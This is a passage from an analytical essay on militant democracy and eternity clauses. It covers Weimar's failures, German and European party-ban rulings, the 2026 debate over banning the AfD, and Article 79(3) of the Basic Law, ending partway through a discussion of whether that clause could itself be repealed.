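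If 51 per cent vote to abolish elections and two voters in a hundred regret their choice a week later, most voters want elections back and have no way to get them. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make such a reversal slower, but the new majority would still have no way to restore elections.

The self-correction argument leaves open which people must be able to correct a decision to join a federation. After 1707 Scottish voters could help to replace the government of Great Britain, but they could not do it alone. The union therefore passes the test if it is enough for the larger electorate to have the power of correction, but not if the Scots had to keep that power for themselves. A right to leave would satisfy the test on either reading.

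Kelsen's rule permits too much, since it lets a bare majority deny every later majority a say. The other arguments support a narrow prohibition. A people may not leave itself without any procedure for replacing its rulers, but whether it may postpone elections or agree to a merger depends on the terms.

### Who decides who the enemies are?

Even a justified prohibition needs someone to apply it. Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, two of the few recent theorists to side with Kelsen, base their objection on this problem. *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), which Baume and Ragazzoni discuss at length, argues that someone must decide who belongs to the political community before excluding democracy's enemies. Voters cannot coherently decide this by democratic procedures, because those procedures presuppose that we already know who may take part. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman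 also think the decision cannot rest on any earlier rule. It therefore contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness", and those who hold the power to exclude can use it against ordinary rivals.

Some cases support their worry. West Germany used its loyalty rules to keep people with far-left sympathies out of the civil service. Romania's Constitutional Court barred Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate, from the presidential election after he had won the first round. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that many observers found the court's reasons unconvincing.

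Baume and Ragazzoni reply that democratic procedures can draw some of these lines. In February 2020 Swiss voters limited public speech by referendum when they extended their law against racism to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. The example is only partly relevant, because nobody lost the right to vote or stand for office. Another reply is that every democracy set the boundaries of its electorate without first voting on who could vote. If that makes a decision arbitrary, the objection applies to ordinary elections too.

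Rijpkema responds by making the rule more precise. A judge would ask whether a party threatens free elections, political competition or free speech, rather than whether it is an enemy of democracy. Borderline cases would remain, as they do with fraud or negligence. But a government can gain power when a party is wrongly banned, which is rarely true when a fraud case is misjudged, so Rijpkema also wants independent courts to make the final decision, preferably with a right of appeal and supervision from outside the country.

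The political theorist Alexander Kirshner had already offered a different answer in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). He argues that anti-democrats keep their claim to take part in politics, and he does not divide citizens into friends and enemies. The state may step in only when anti-democrats violate, or are about to violate, other people's right to participate. Even then, he thinks, excluding them harms democracy to some degree, and those who order it must answer for that harm.

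Kirshner's approach leaves much less room for arbitrary choices, because it depends on what people do. It would have allowed action against the National Socialists long before 1933, given their attempted coup and street violence. It works less well against a party that obeys every law until it takes power. Acting before then requires judging the party's intentions, where the risk of error and abuse is greatest. An eternity clause avoids this problem by forbidding a decision to abolish democracy instead of forbidding the party, though a court still has to recognise such a decision when it is made.

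## What does militant democracy do, and does it protect democracies?

Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who left Germany after the Nazis took power, set out the doctrine of militant democracy in two articles in the *American Political Science Review* in June and August 1937. West Germany later wrote a version of it into its constitution. German politicians are now arguing about whether to use it against the Alternative for Germany (AfD), one of the country's largest parties.

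### Loewenstein's list

Loewenstein thought fascism was a technique for taking power rather than a body of ideas. Fascist programmes were vague and differed from country to country, but the methods were much the same: uniforms, marches, private armies, intimidation and emotional propaganda. These methods depended on democratic freedoms, and Loewenstein called the mechanism of democracy "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city". A fascist party used the right of assembly to stage its marches, the free press to slander ministers, and its seats in parliament to obstruct business.

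If fascism was a technique, legislators could outlaw its methods one by one. The second article listed more than a dozen kinds of law that European democracies had already passed. They included bans on subversive parties, private armies, party uniforms, incitement, the glorifying of political criminals and attempts to win over soldiers. Loewenstein also wanted governments to dismiss disloyal officials and keep a political police force to watch extremists.

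He accepted that democracies might have to become "authoritarian" for a time, but said little about who would decide which movements were fascist. The list also reflects the 1930s. Much of it doesn't apply to a party with no uniforms or private army, so a government facing such a party is left with the bluntest measure, an outright ban.

### What Weimar already had

The Weimar Republic had many of these laws. In July 1922, a month after right-wing assassins killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, the Reichstag passed a Law for the Protection of the Republic. It set up a special court and let the authorities ban hostile associations. Prussia banned the National Socialist party that November, and a year later the army command banned it nationwide after Hitler's failed coup in Munich.

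Judges applied the law unevenly. It required them to deport foreigners convicted of high treason, and Hitler was an Austrian citizen. The Munich court that convicted him in 1924 refused to deport him, holding that the rule could not apply to a man who thought and felt as German as he did. It sentenced him to five years, but he left prison that December and refounded the Nazi Party two months later. The statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right between 1919 and 1922, for which the courts executed nobody, and 22 by the left, for which they executed ten people.

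The ban also did not determine the party's election results. In May 1924, while it was in force, National Socialists and their allies ran under another name and won 6.5 per cent of the vote. Once legal again, the party won only 2.6 per cent in 1928, when the economy had recovered, and 18.3 per cent in 1930, when it was collapsing.

In April 1932 Wilhelm Groener, the minister for defence and the interior, persuaded President Hindenburg to dissolve the SA, the National Socialists' private army. Its roughly 400,000 men did not resist. But General Kurt von Schleicher, one of Groener's subordinates, wanted the party to support a right-wing government, and he turned the army leadership against the ban. Groener resigned as defence minister in May, and Chancellor Brüning fell soon afterwards. In June the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban to win Hitler's toleration. A month later an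 SA march through Altona, near Hamburg, ended in a gunfight that killed 18 people. Papen used the violence to justify deposing the Prussian government, which had done more than most to restrain the National Socialists.

Weimar had laws, but it lacked judges and ministers who wanted to enforce them against the right. A longer list of laws from Loewenstein would not have solved that problem.

### The Basic Law's instruments

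The drafters of the Basic Law, West Germany's 1949 constitution, moved the power to ban parties from ministers to a new Federal Constitutional Court.

| Instrument | Who may start it | Who decides | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party ban, Article 21(2) | Federal government, Bundestag or Bundesrat | Constitutional Court | Two bans, 1952 and 1956 |
| Loss of party funding, Article 21(3) | Federal government, Bundestag or Bundesrat | Constitutional Court | One party, 2024 |
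| Forfeiture of rights, Article 18 | Federal government, Bundestag or a state government | Constitutional Court | Four applications between 1952 and 1992, all unsuccessful |
| Ban on an association, Article 9(2) | Federal or state interior minister | The same minister, subject to the administrative courts | Many |

The Bundestag is the elected federal parliament, and the Bundesrat represents the state governments. A state government may also apply for a ban on a party that operates only within its state.

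A ban dissolves the party and forbids any replacement, and its members usually lose their seats. A party denied funding also loses its tax advantages. The denial lasts six years and can be renewed. Forfeiture applies to individuals who have used rights such as free speech and assembly to fight the constitutional order, and it removes the protection of those rights.

Parties have much better protection than other associations. Schönberger (2026) explains in *Rechtswissenschaftliches Gutachten zur Bewertung des Gutachtens „Ist die Alternative für Deutschland verfassungswidrig?“* that only the Constitutional Court can decide with binding force that a party is unconstitutional. Until it does, the domestic intelligence service may watch the party and classify it as extremist, but the party stays legal.

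The Court can ban a party only if two-thirds of the judges in the responsible chamber agree, which normally means six out of eight. In 2003 this rule ended the first case against the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small neo-Nazi party. The intelligence services had been paying informants in the NPD's leadership, so it was unclear how much of the evidence came from people working for the state. Four of the seven judges then sitting wanted to continue, but the three who did not were enough to stop the case.

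### Four German rulings

On 23 October 1952 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Socialist Reich Party, which former National Socialists had founded and which had won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. The Basic Law allows a ban on parties that seek to impair or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The judges defined this order by a list that included human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, several competing parties and the right to form an opposition. The party's leaders ran it from the top down and demanded obedience, and the Court took this as evidence of how they would run the state.

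The Court banned the Communist Party on 17 August 1956, nearly five years after the government had applied. The judges held that a party could be banned only if it took an "actively combative, aggressive" attitude towards the basic order, not merely for rejecting it. But they did not require that the party have any chance of success. The Communists had won 2.2 per cent of the vote in 1953 and had no seats in the Bundestag.

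In the second NPD case, decided on 17 January 2017, the Court changed the test for banning a party in two ways. It reduced the basic order to three principles: human dignity (which the eternity clause, Article 79(3), also protects), democracy and the rule of law. It also abandoned its 1956 view that a party's chances did not matter, and now requires concrete and weighty signs that the party could possibly succeed. German lawyers call this requirement potentiality. The judges found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state based on ethnic descent and was working towards this methodically, but they refused to ban the party because it had no realistic prospect of success.

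Parliament responded that summer by amending the Basic Law so that the Court could cut off a party's funding without having to find that the party might achieve its aims. The Court still had to find that the party was working towards those aims in a planned way. On 23 January 2024 it excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), from public funding for six years.

The potentiality rule spares harmless parties, but it leaves little time in which a ban is both allowed and useful. Hitler's party might have been too weak to ban in 1928, when it had 12 seats. If the government had applied for a ban just after the election of September 1930, when the party won 107 seats, a case as long as the second NPD case (a little over three years) would have ended in the autumn of 1933, months after the Enabling Act. A case as quick as the one against the Socialist Reich Party would have ended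 in August 1931. Meier, in *Wie weiter mit dem Parteiverbot*, objects that the threshold is also unclear, and would prefer a test that depended less on a party's ideology.

### The European test

A banned party can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The leading case concerns Refah, an Islamist party that was the largest in Turkey's parliament and had led the government until June 1997. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998 for acting against secularism.

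In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey*, decided on 13 February 2003, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld Turkey's ban on the Welfare Party. The court considered whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the party could be held responsible for what its leaders and members had said and done, and whether those words and acts, taken together, clearly showed that the party advocated a society incompatible with democracy.

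The Court answered yes to all three questions, relying on statements by Refah politicians in favour of religious law, separate legal systems for different faiths and the possible use of force. It held that a state did not have to wait until a party had begun to carry out its plans. As evidence that the danger was imminent, it cited a January 1997 poll that put Refah at 38 per cent and forecast that it could reach 67 per cent about four years later. Under this reasoning, as under Germany's potentiality test, a party's popularity strengthens the legal case for banning it, but banning a more popular party also deprives more people of their representatives.

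### The case against the AfD

The AfD began in 2013 as a party opposed to the euro and moved to the far right as it grew. In June 2026 the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a legal campaign group, published an opinion of well over 1,400 pages concluding that the party was unconstitutional. The group's researchers spent a year on the evidence, which included 2.9 million social media posts, 55,000 press releases and 77,000 parliamentary documents, according to DW's *German lawyers* (2026).

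The GFF asked Christoph Möllers, a law professor who had represented the Bundesrat against the NPD, to review the opinion. Möllers, in *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte zu den Aussichten eines Parteiverbotsverfahrens*, lists five fields in which it found the AfD hostile to the constitution:

- discrimination against Muslims
- an ethnic definition of the German people
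- stripping asylum seekers of their rights
- degrading sexual minorities
- suppressing political opponents

The opinion did not find enough evidence that the AfD wants to abolish parliamentary democracy or dismantle the rule of law.

Möllers calls the opinion the strongest evidence so far against the party. He is less sure about the findings on Muslims and sexual minorities, because he draws a stricter line between discrimination and a violation of human dignity. He also thinks the AfD's national programme contains nothing clearly unconstitutional, so a case would have to rely on what its politicians say and do, which would make it more complex than the case against the NPD. He has no doubt that the AfD meets the potentiality requirement.

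The finding on political opponents matters most for self-government. The opinion collected more than 200 statements calling for the prosecution of opponents, and it names 22 of those opponents. The statements came from the party's national leaders as well as its fringe, and generally attacked political decisions rather than identifiable crimes. In 2019 Alice Weidel, now the AfD's co-leader, promised to make sure Angela Merkel ended up in court. Möllers has no serious doubts about this part of the opinion, though he notes that the party's programme doesn't call for such prosecutions.

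Rijpkema's test from the previous section protects only elections, party competition and free speech, so under it a ban would have to rest mainly on this evidence. The ethnic definition of the people would count too if the AfD meant to take the vote from naturalised citizens. But about 800 pages of the opinion deal with human dignity and about 100 with democracy, so the case is better documented as a defence of minorities than of self-government.

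The AfD denies having any aims against the basic order. Weidel dismissed the opinion as the work of AI, because the researchers had used the model Claude Opus to analyse some of the statements. DW reports that people checked the results.

### Who has the votes?

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt with 43.8 per cent of the vote, as the news agency dpa reported in *Merz* (2026). In early December its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, had a chance of becoming the party's first state premier. The victory revived the debate about banning the party, but by early December none of the three bodies that can apply for a ban had done so.

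Germany's federal government is unlikely to seek a ban on the AfD. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, considers the legal hurdle very high and says a ban would not solve the problems that AfD voters see.

In January 2025, just before an election, 124 of the Bundestag's 733 members supported a motion for a ban. In the present house of 630, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left together won 269 seats. If every member voted, the three parties would need 47 more votes for a majority, nearly all from Merz's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies.

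The Bundesrat is closer to a majority for an application, which needs 35 of its 69 votes. In October the sociologist Gerald Knaus estimated that supporters were three votes short, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Each state must cast all its votes the same way, and a state whose coalition partners disagree usually abstains, which has the same effect as voting no. *Özdemir will AfD-Verbotsprüfung ohne Berliner Linken-Stimmen* (2026) reports that Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg and a leading supporter of a ban, does not want to depend on a Left-led government in Berlin for the missing votes.

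Özdemir and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, have proposed a narrower case against the "ethnic-nationalist" part of the party, aimed at its branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* also describes a proposal by Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, for the federal and state governments to review the evidence together before deciding anything. Knauth's *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026) reported on 4 December that Germany's interior ministers had discussed the AfD in Hamburg but agreed on no joint steps. The state premiers were due to meet on 10 December.

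### Arguments for and against a ban

Supporters argue that waiting is the greater risk. A state premier and his ministers control police, schools and an intelligence service. A journalist in Hamburg asked the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, whether other agencies could still share information with Saxony-Anhalt if an AfD politician ran its interior ministry. He answered that agencies share only what others need to know. In August n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported that at least 1,051 lawyers had called for an immediate application for a ban. Supporters also point out that Article 21 makes no exception for popular parties. A ban would leave AfD voters free to support another party that wanted less immigration, as long as it accepted the basic order and was not the AfD under a new name.

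Opponents doubt that banning the AfD would work. Boris Rhein, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse, warns that a case could last years and still fail, and Markus Söder, who leads the Bavarian conservatives, fears making the party a martyr. If the Court refused a ban, the AfD could present the judgment as proof that the party is democratic. UnHerd (2026) argues that the other parties missed their chance three or four years ago, when the AfD had half its present support.

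A deeper objection is that a ban would benefit the banned party's rivals. The AfD complains that a ban would ignore more than ten million voters (AfD (2025)). Höpner (2024) argues that a ban appeals to politicians partly because it could remove a growing rival through the courts. The seat numbers in the Bundestag support his argument. The AfD won 152 seats in 2025. If a ban left those seats empty, 478 members would remain, and the three left-of-centre parties, with 269 seats, would have a majority that voters had not given them. New votes in the constituencies the AfD had won would not change this. The Court would probably not rule before the next election, but the same problem would arise in any parliament where the AfD was strong.

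This conflict of interest is a good reason to leave the decision to judges, as Germany does. It is a weaker reason never to ask them for a ban, because if a party could not be banned whenever its rivals would benefit, every party large enough to be dangerous would be protected. The narrower case against four of the AfD's state branches would affect fewer voters, and those bringing it could choose the strongest evidence. But those branches are in the states where the AfD is most popular.

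### Democracies that survived the 1930s

In *Defending Democracy* (2005), the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia compared five European countries that had strong extremist parties between the world wars. Democracy collapsed from within in Italy and Germany but survived in Belgium, Finland and Czechoslovakia, at least until foreign armies invaded.

Capoccia pays particular attention to the mainstream party closest to the extremists, which has the most to gain from an alliance with them. In Italy the liberal leader Giovanni Giolitti put Fascists on his electoral list in 1921, and in Germany conservatives brought Hitler into office. In the countries where democracy survived, enough conservative leaders sided with their democratic rivals. These leaders placed new restrictions on extremists and tried to win back their more moderate followers.

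Belgium is the clearest example. The fascist Rex party won 21 seats in 1936, and the next year its leader, Léon Degrelle, forced a by-election in Brussels to show his strength. All the other parties stood aside for the prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, who beat him by about 76 per cent to 19. Rex fell to four seats in 1939 without having been banned.

In Finland, armed supporters of the far-right Lapua movement gathered at Mäntsälä in February 1932 and demanded a new government. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative whom the movement had helped to elect, told them on the radio to go home, and most did. The government then dissolved the movement under a law that Lapua had demanded for use against Communists.

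Czechoslovakia shows that a ban alone can achieve little. In October 1933 the government moved to ban the National Socialist party of its German minority, but the party dissolved itself first. Konrad Henlein founded a replacement within days. In the 1935 election it won about two-thirds of the German vote, and more votes than any other party in the country.

Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the laws from that of the politicians who passed them. Conservatives who are willing to restrict the far right are usually also unwilling to govern with it, and that refusal, rather than the laws, may have saved these democracies. The Weimar evidence is consistent with this explanation, since the SA ban failed when the conservatives around Hindenburg stopped supporting it.

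### What happens to the voters?

More recent bans and prosecutions have had very different results.

| Party | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party, Germany | Banned 1952 | No far-right successor entered the Bundestag for decades |
| Communist Party, Germany | Banned 1956 | A new Communist party, founded in 1968, stayed below 1 per cent nationally |
| Refah, Turkey | Dissolved 1998 | Former members founded the AKP, which won 34 per cent and took power in 2002 |
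| Batasuna, Spain | Banned 2003 | ETA, the armed group it was linked to, stopped its attacks in 2011; a legal successor coalition won 25 per cent in the Basque region in 2012 |
| Vlaams Blok, Belgium | Linked associations convicted of racism 2004 | Renamed itself Vlaams Belang; fell from 24 per cent in Flanders to 6 in 2014, then recovered to 23 in 2024 |
| Golden Dawn, Greece | Leaders convicted of running a criminal organisation 2020 | A party backed by one of the convicted men won 4.7 per cent in 2023 |

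Other factors may explain the apparent success of the West German bans. Both parties were small, the economy was growing fast, and Konrad Adenauer's governments were absorbing many right-wing voters. Meier calls the bans politically ineffective. They also did harm, as the authorities investigated well over 100,000 people for Communist activity in the 1950s and 1960s, and courts convicted several thousand.

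Refah comes closest to the AfD in size, and its ban failed. The politicians who founded the AKP, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dropped much of Refah's religious programme, so the ban may have moderated them for a while. But it did not keep them from power, and Turkey later became much less democratic under Erdoğan. The Spanish case is more encouraging because the successor party had to reject violence before the courts would let it run, though police work and a loss of public support had also weakened ETA.

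The political scientist Tim Bale compared the Turkish, Spanish and Belgian cases in 2007 and concluded that party bans need not turn out badly. The later history of Vlaams Belang and the AKP supports that conclusion less well than the evidence he had then.

The evidence is better on voters' immediate reaction to a prosecution. Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese studied Dutch polls from around January 2009, when a court ordered that the politician Geert Wilders be prosecuted for hate speech. They estimated that the decision raised support for his party by one to five percentage points. However, Wilders remained free to campaign, which leaders of a banned party would find difficult. In Germany, an application to ban the AfD might therefore help the party in the years before a ruling, even if a ban hurt it afterwards.

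### When governments misuse the power

Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Move Forward party on 7 August 2024. The party had won the most seats in the May 2023 election after promising to soften the law that punishes insults to the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison. The court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the country's democratic system, in which the king is head of state, and barred the party's leaders from politics for ten years. The party's remaining members of parliament joined the new People's Party within two days. The same court had dissolved Move Forward's predecessor, Future Forward, in 2020.

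The Thai judges used the language of militant democracy against Move Forward, a party that wanted to change a criminal law through parliament. The case is consistent with the objection that any power to name democracy's enemies is partly arbitrary, but more precise criteria would have made the ruling harder to justify. Move Forward did not threaten elections or party competition, and it would have won the case easily under Rijpkema's test.

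In Estonia the government did not need a court to stop the Vaps movement, a far-right veterans' league that looked likely to do well in the 1934 elections. That March the head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared a state of emergency, arrested the movement's leaders and postponed the elections. A year later he banned all political parties. These measures kept the Vaps movement out of power, but Estonians still lost the ability to replace their rulers.

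Germany guards against this by letting politicians apply for a ban but leaving the decision to judges. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each choose half of those judges by a two-thirds majority, which usually forces government and opposition to agree on candidates. In December 2024 parliament wrote the Court's size and the judges' twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, to make the Court harder for a future government to capture. It left the two-thirds rule in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority in the Bundestag can change.

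## What is an eternity clause, and how does it work?

An eternity clause protects certain principles from being abolished by constitutional amendment. An amendment that abolishes them is void, however many votes it receives. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law. Garlicki and Roznai (2019) note in *Introduction*, an editorial on unamendable provisions in Europe, that its drafters had the Weimar Republic in mind.

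### What Article 79(3) protects

The Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) has three rules about amendments, all in Article 79. Paragraph 1 requires an amending law to change the text expressly. Paragraph 2 requires two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the Bundesrat's votes. Paragraph 3 forbids amendments that affect any of the following:

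- the division of the country into states
- the states' participation, in principle, in making federal law
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20

Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights, and makes the basic rights binding on parliament, government and courts. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. All state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections, other votes, and separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Parliament must obey the constitution, and the government and the courts must obey the law.

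The clause covers Articles 1 and 20. The articles between them, on matters such as free speech, assembly and property, are not themselves protected from amendment. Parliament may narrow these rights if it respects human dignity and leaves enough freedom for democracy to work. It may also replace the electoral system, redraw state borders or change the borrowing rules, as it did in March 2025 to allow a fund of up to 500 billion euros for infrastructure.

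A dispute about surveillance tested how far parliament can cut into a basic right. In 1968 parliament amended Article 10 so that the state could, in security cases, intercept letters and telephone calls without telling the person affected, and could replace court review with review by people parliament appointed. In December 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority thought that Article 79(3) stops parliament from giving up a principle but lets it adapt one to a special situation. The dissenters, Geller, v. Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), considered the amendment void. They objected that the majority had saved it by reading in a duty to inform people afterwards, which the wording plainly did not contain.

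The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) concerned a 1998 amendment that let the police bug the homes of people suspected of especially serious crimes. The judges upheld the amendment but ruled that human dignity absolutely protects a core of private life. If a suspect begins to tell his wife about his feelings, the police must stop listening and delete what they have recorded, however serious the crime. A conversation about a crime he has committed falls outside this core. The judges found much of the statute implementing the amendment unconstitutional because it lacked adequate safeguards. Two of the eight judges thought the amendment itself was void.

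The Court upheld both amendments, so in these cases the clause limited how the state could use its new powers but did not remove them from the constitution. The Court has been firmer about democracy itself. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), on a European Union treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court placed the right to choose rulers by free and equal vote among the principles that no amendment may affect.

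### The Enabling Act as a bill today

If a German government introduced the Enabling Act of 1933 today, with only the names of the institutions changed, it could present the bill as an ordinary statute or as a constitutional amendment.

If parliament passed the Enabling Act again as an ordinary statute, it would fail under Article 80(1) of Germany's Basic Law. That article lets parliament authorise ministers to issue statutory instruments, which rank below statutes, but the authorising law must specify the content, purpose and scope of the power. A law could, for example, let the economics minister ration natural gas (content) to keep homes and hospitals warm during a shortage (purpose), by cutting deliveries to factories by up to 30 per cent for one winter (scope). The Enabling Act let the cabinet pass laws on any subject for any reason. In 1951 the Constitutional Court held that an authorisation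 is too vague if nobody can foresee when ministers will use it and to what end. The Act would also fail because it let the cabinet make full statutes, and even override the constitution.

The government would therefore need an amendment, and Article 79(1) would rule out the bill in its original form because an amendment must expressly change the text of the Basic Law. Weimar parliaments sometimes used a two-thirds majority to pass laws, including the Enabling Act, that departed from the constitution without changing its text, so nobody could tell from the text which parts still applied. Today the Act's drafters would have to write the cabinet's powers into the Basic Law, perhaps as a new Article 77a. Each cabinet law that departed from the Basic Law would also have to change the text, unless the drafters amended Article 79(1) as well. They might be able to do so, since Article 79(3) does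 not list Article 79(1).

Under Article 79(2), a bill to amend the Basic Law would need 420 votes in the present Bundestag of 630 members and 46 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat. Under Weimar's rule, which counted only the members present, 280 votes could have been enough in a house of this size.

The Reichstag's vote of 1933 would have passed under the stricter modern rule, but with only twelve votes to spare. Under that rule, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, so the nineteen deputies of the Bavarian People's Party could have defeated the Act by staying at home. Arresting Communists would not have lowered the number of votes needed, and Frick's scheme for counting absentees as present would have been useless.

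A frightened parliament can still produce a two-thirds majority, and then the outcome depends on Article 79(3).

| What the 1933 Act provided | Protected principle | Likely result today |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinet may pass any national law | States' part in lawmaking; separate legislative and executive bodies | Void |
| These laws may depart from the constitution | Parliament must obey the constitution; basic rights bind all state authority | Void |
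| The chancellor signs laws in place of the president | None | Allowed on its own |
| The cabinet may conclude treaties without parliament | Democracy; separate bodies | Doubtful, and probably void for all treaties |
| The Act expires after four years | No exception for temporary amendments | Does not save the rest |

The simplest objection is that cabinet laws would bypass the Bundesrat, because Article 79(3) explicitly protects the states' role in lawmaking. Another objection is based on the separation of powers. Tatham (2011), in *Central European Constitutional Courts in the face of EU membership*, explains that Article 20(2) implies that parliament, government and courts have separate tasks and check one another.

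Even if the bill required the Bundesrat's consent and forbade the cabinet to depart from Articles 1 and 20, it would almost certainly fail, because the cabinet could still legislate on every subject without the Bundestag. The Constitutional Court reasoned in 2009 that elections lose their meaning if the body voters elect has too little left to decide.

The government's best argument, drawn from the 1970 surveillance ruling, would be that it was merely adapting a principle to an emergency for four years. That would be hard to believe of an Act with no limit on its subject matter. Article 81 of the Basic Law already provides a much narrower procedure, which no government has ever used, for a chancellor who has lost the Bundestag's support but remains in office. If the Bundestag rejects an urgent bill, the president can declare a "legislative emergency" at the government's request and with the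 Bundesrat's consent. The bill can then become law with the consent of the Bundesrat alone. Each chancellor can use this procedure only within one six-month period, and never to amend or suspend the Basic Law.

### Anschütz against Schmitt

The Weimar constitution had no eternity clause, and lawyers disagreed about whether the power to amend it had limits anyway. Gerhard Anschütz thought it had none, because the constitution was at the legislature's disposal, not above it. His position was clear, since anyone could count the votes for an amendment. Somebody would have to identify any unwritten limit, and the constitution had given nobody that task.

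Carl Schmitt took the opposite view in *Constitutional Theory* (1928). He distinguished the constitution, meaning a people's fundamental decisions about how to live together, from constitutional laws, the many detailed provisions that happen to be in the same document. Parliament could amend these laws but could not use its amending power to reverse the fundamental decisions. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) gives some of Schmitt's examples. An amendment could not abolish the right to vote, remove a constitution's federal elements or turn a president into a monarch. Only the people could make such changes, through their constituent power.

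Richard Thoma shared Anschütz's general view but made some exceptions. For instance, he thought parliament could not dissolve itself without following the normal procedures.

Schmitt had the better account of amendment, since replacing a constitution is not amending it. But he wanted the president to guard the constitution, and in 1933 the president was Hindenburg, who signed the Enabling Act. Schmitt's theory also let him accept the Act, which was too sweeping to be a valid amendment but which he could praise as the work of a national revolution. A limit that binds parliament but not "the people" offers little protection when a dictator claims to speak for the people. Anschütz, who had seen no limits on amendment, gave up his professorship in 1933 because he could not in good conscience teach the new regime's law.

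The Basic Law adopted a limit much like Schmitt's, but stated it in the text and assigned a court to apply it. This answered the most practical objection to his theory, that nobody could tell where the limit was.

### Amending power as a trust

Yaniv Roznai, an Israeli constitutional lawyer, reaches a conclusion similar to Schmitt's by a different argument. He argues that a people makes a constitution and, in its amendment clause, delegates some of its power to a body such as parliament. Parliament holds the amending power as a trustee, on the people's terms and for their purposes. A trustee who destroys the trust exceeds his authority even if he follows the correct procedure, so on this view parliament cannot use the amending power to abdicate.

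The theory also answers the objection that a new amendment should override an old eternity clause because a later law normally overrides an earlier one of the same rank. Roznai replies that the clause ranks higher, because it comes from the people and the amendment comes from their trustee. The clause therefore prevails, just as a constitution prevails over a statute.

Some critics accept that the amending power is delegated but deny that it must therefore be limited. A homeowner can authorise an agent to repaint a house or to sell it, and the agent's power depends on the terms of the authorisation. An explicit eternity clause sets such terms for the amending power. Where a constitution has no such clause, Roznai infers a limit from the purpose of amendment. His argument is weaker there because judges have to supply terms that nobody wrote.

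It is also doubtful whether "the people" created the German trust. The preamble attributes the Basic Law to their constituent power, but they never voted on it. The state parliaments chose the drafters, the occupying powers had to approve the text, and Article 144 required ratification only by two-thirds of the state parliaments. Roznai acknowledges that foreign powers have imposed some constitutions, including Germany's. The Basic Law's authority today rests more convincingly on decades of free elections in which Germans could have backed parties that wanted to replace it.

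The theory is awkward for dictatorships that become democracies, because it forbids amendments that change a constitution's identity. Hungary ended communist rule largely by amending its 1949 constitution, and Chile restored democracy partly by amending one inherited from a military regime. By this theory, both countries exceeded the amending power. Roznai points to the problems of legitimacy that followed, and he quotes Bruce Ackerman's advice that post-communist countries should make a clean break. A simpler answer is that no free people had made those constitutions, so changing their identity did not betray the people's trust.

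### From Norway to India

Eternity clauses have become more common. Roznai counts them in 17 per cent of constitutions enacted from 1789 to 1944, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013.

An early example is Article 112 (now Article 121) of Norway's 1814 constitution, which forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its spirit but does not list those principles. The US constitution of 1787 already had narrower clauses. It protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808, and it still forbids amendments that take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. These examples suggest that an eternity clause can protect whatever its drafters had to concede to reach an agreement, so Roznai's figures do not measure how many constitutions protect democracy.

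India's Supreme Court created a similar limit even though the country's constitution has no eternity clause. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged land reform laws that threatened the monastery's property. On 24 April 1973 the court ruled, seven to six, that parliament may amend any article of the constitution but may not alter its "basic structure".

The reasoning came partly from Germany. In 1965 the German scholar Dietrich Conrad asked an Indian audience whether a ruling party that saw its majority shrinking could amend the constitution to give the amending power to the president, who acts on the prime minister's advice. Such an amendment would have been an enabling act. Conrad argued that no amending body can remove the "fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority". Roznai notes that Justice Khanna quoted Conrad's sentence in the Kesavananda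 case.

The Indian approach can deal with threats that no drafter foresaw, but it gives judges much more discretion. The judges in the majority listed different features of the basic structure, and later courts have added more. German judges also have to interpret broad words such as "democracy", but they cannot add to the list of protected articles.

Austria's constitution has no eternity clause, but a "total revision" requires a referendum. According to Tatham, the Austrian Constitutional Court began in 1952 to identify the constitution's basic principles, including democracy, the rule of law and federalism. Changing any of them counts as a total revision, which is why Austria held a referendum in 1994 before joining the European Union. The requirement keeps politicians from abandoning these principles on their own, but it would not stop a majority of voters from abolishing democracy.

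### Could parliament repeal the clause first?

Article 79(3) does not explicitly protect itself from amendment. A parliament with a two-thirds majority might therefore first repeal it and then abolish elections, without breaking the literal wording of any rule in force at the time of each step.

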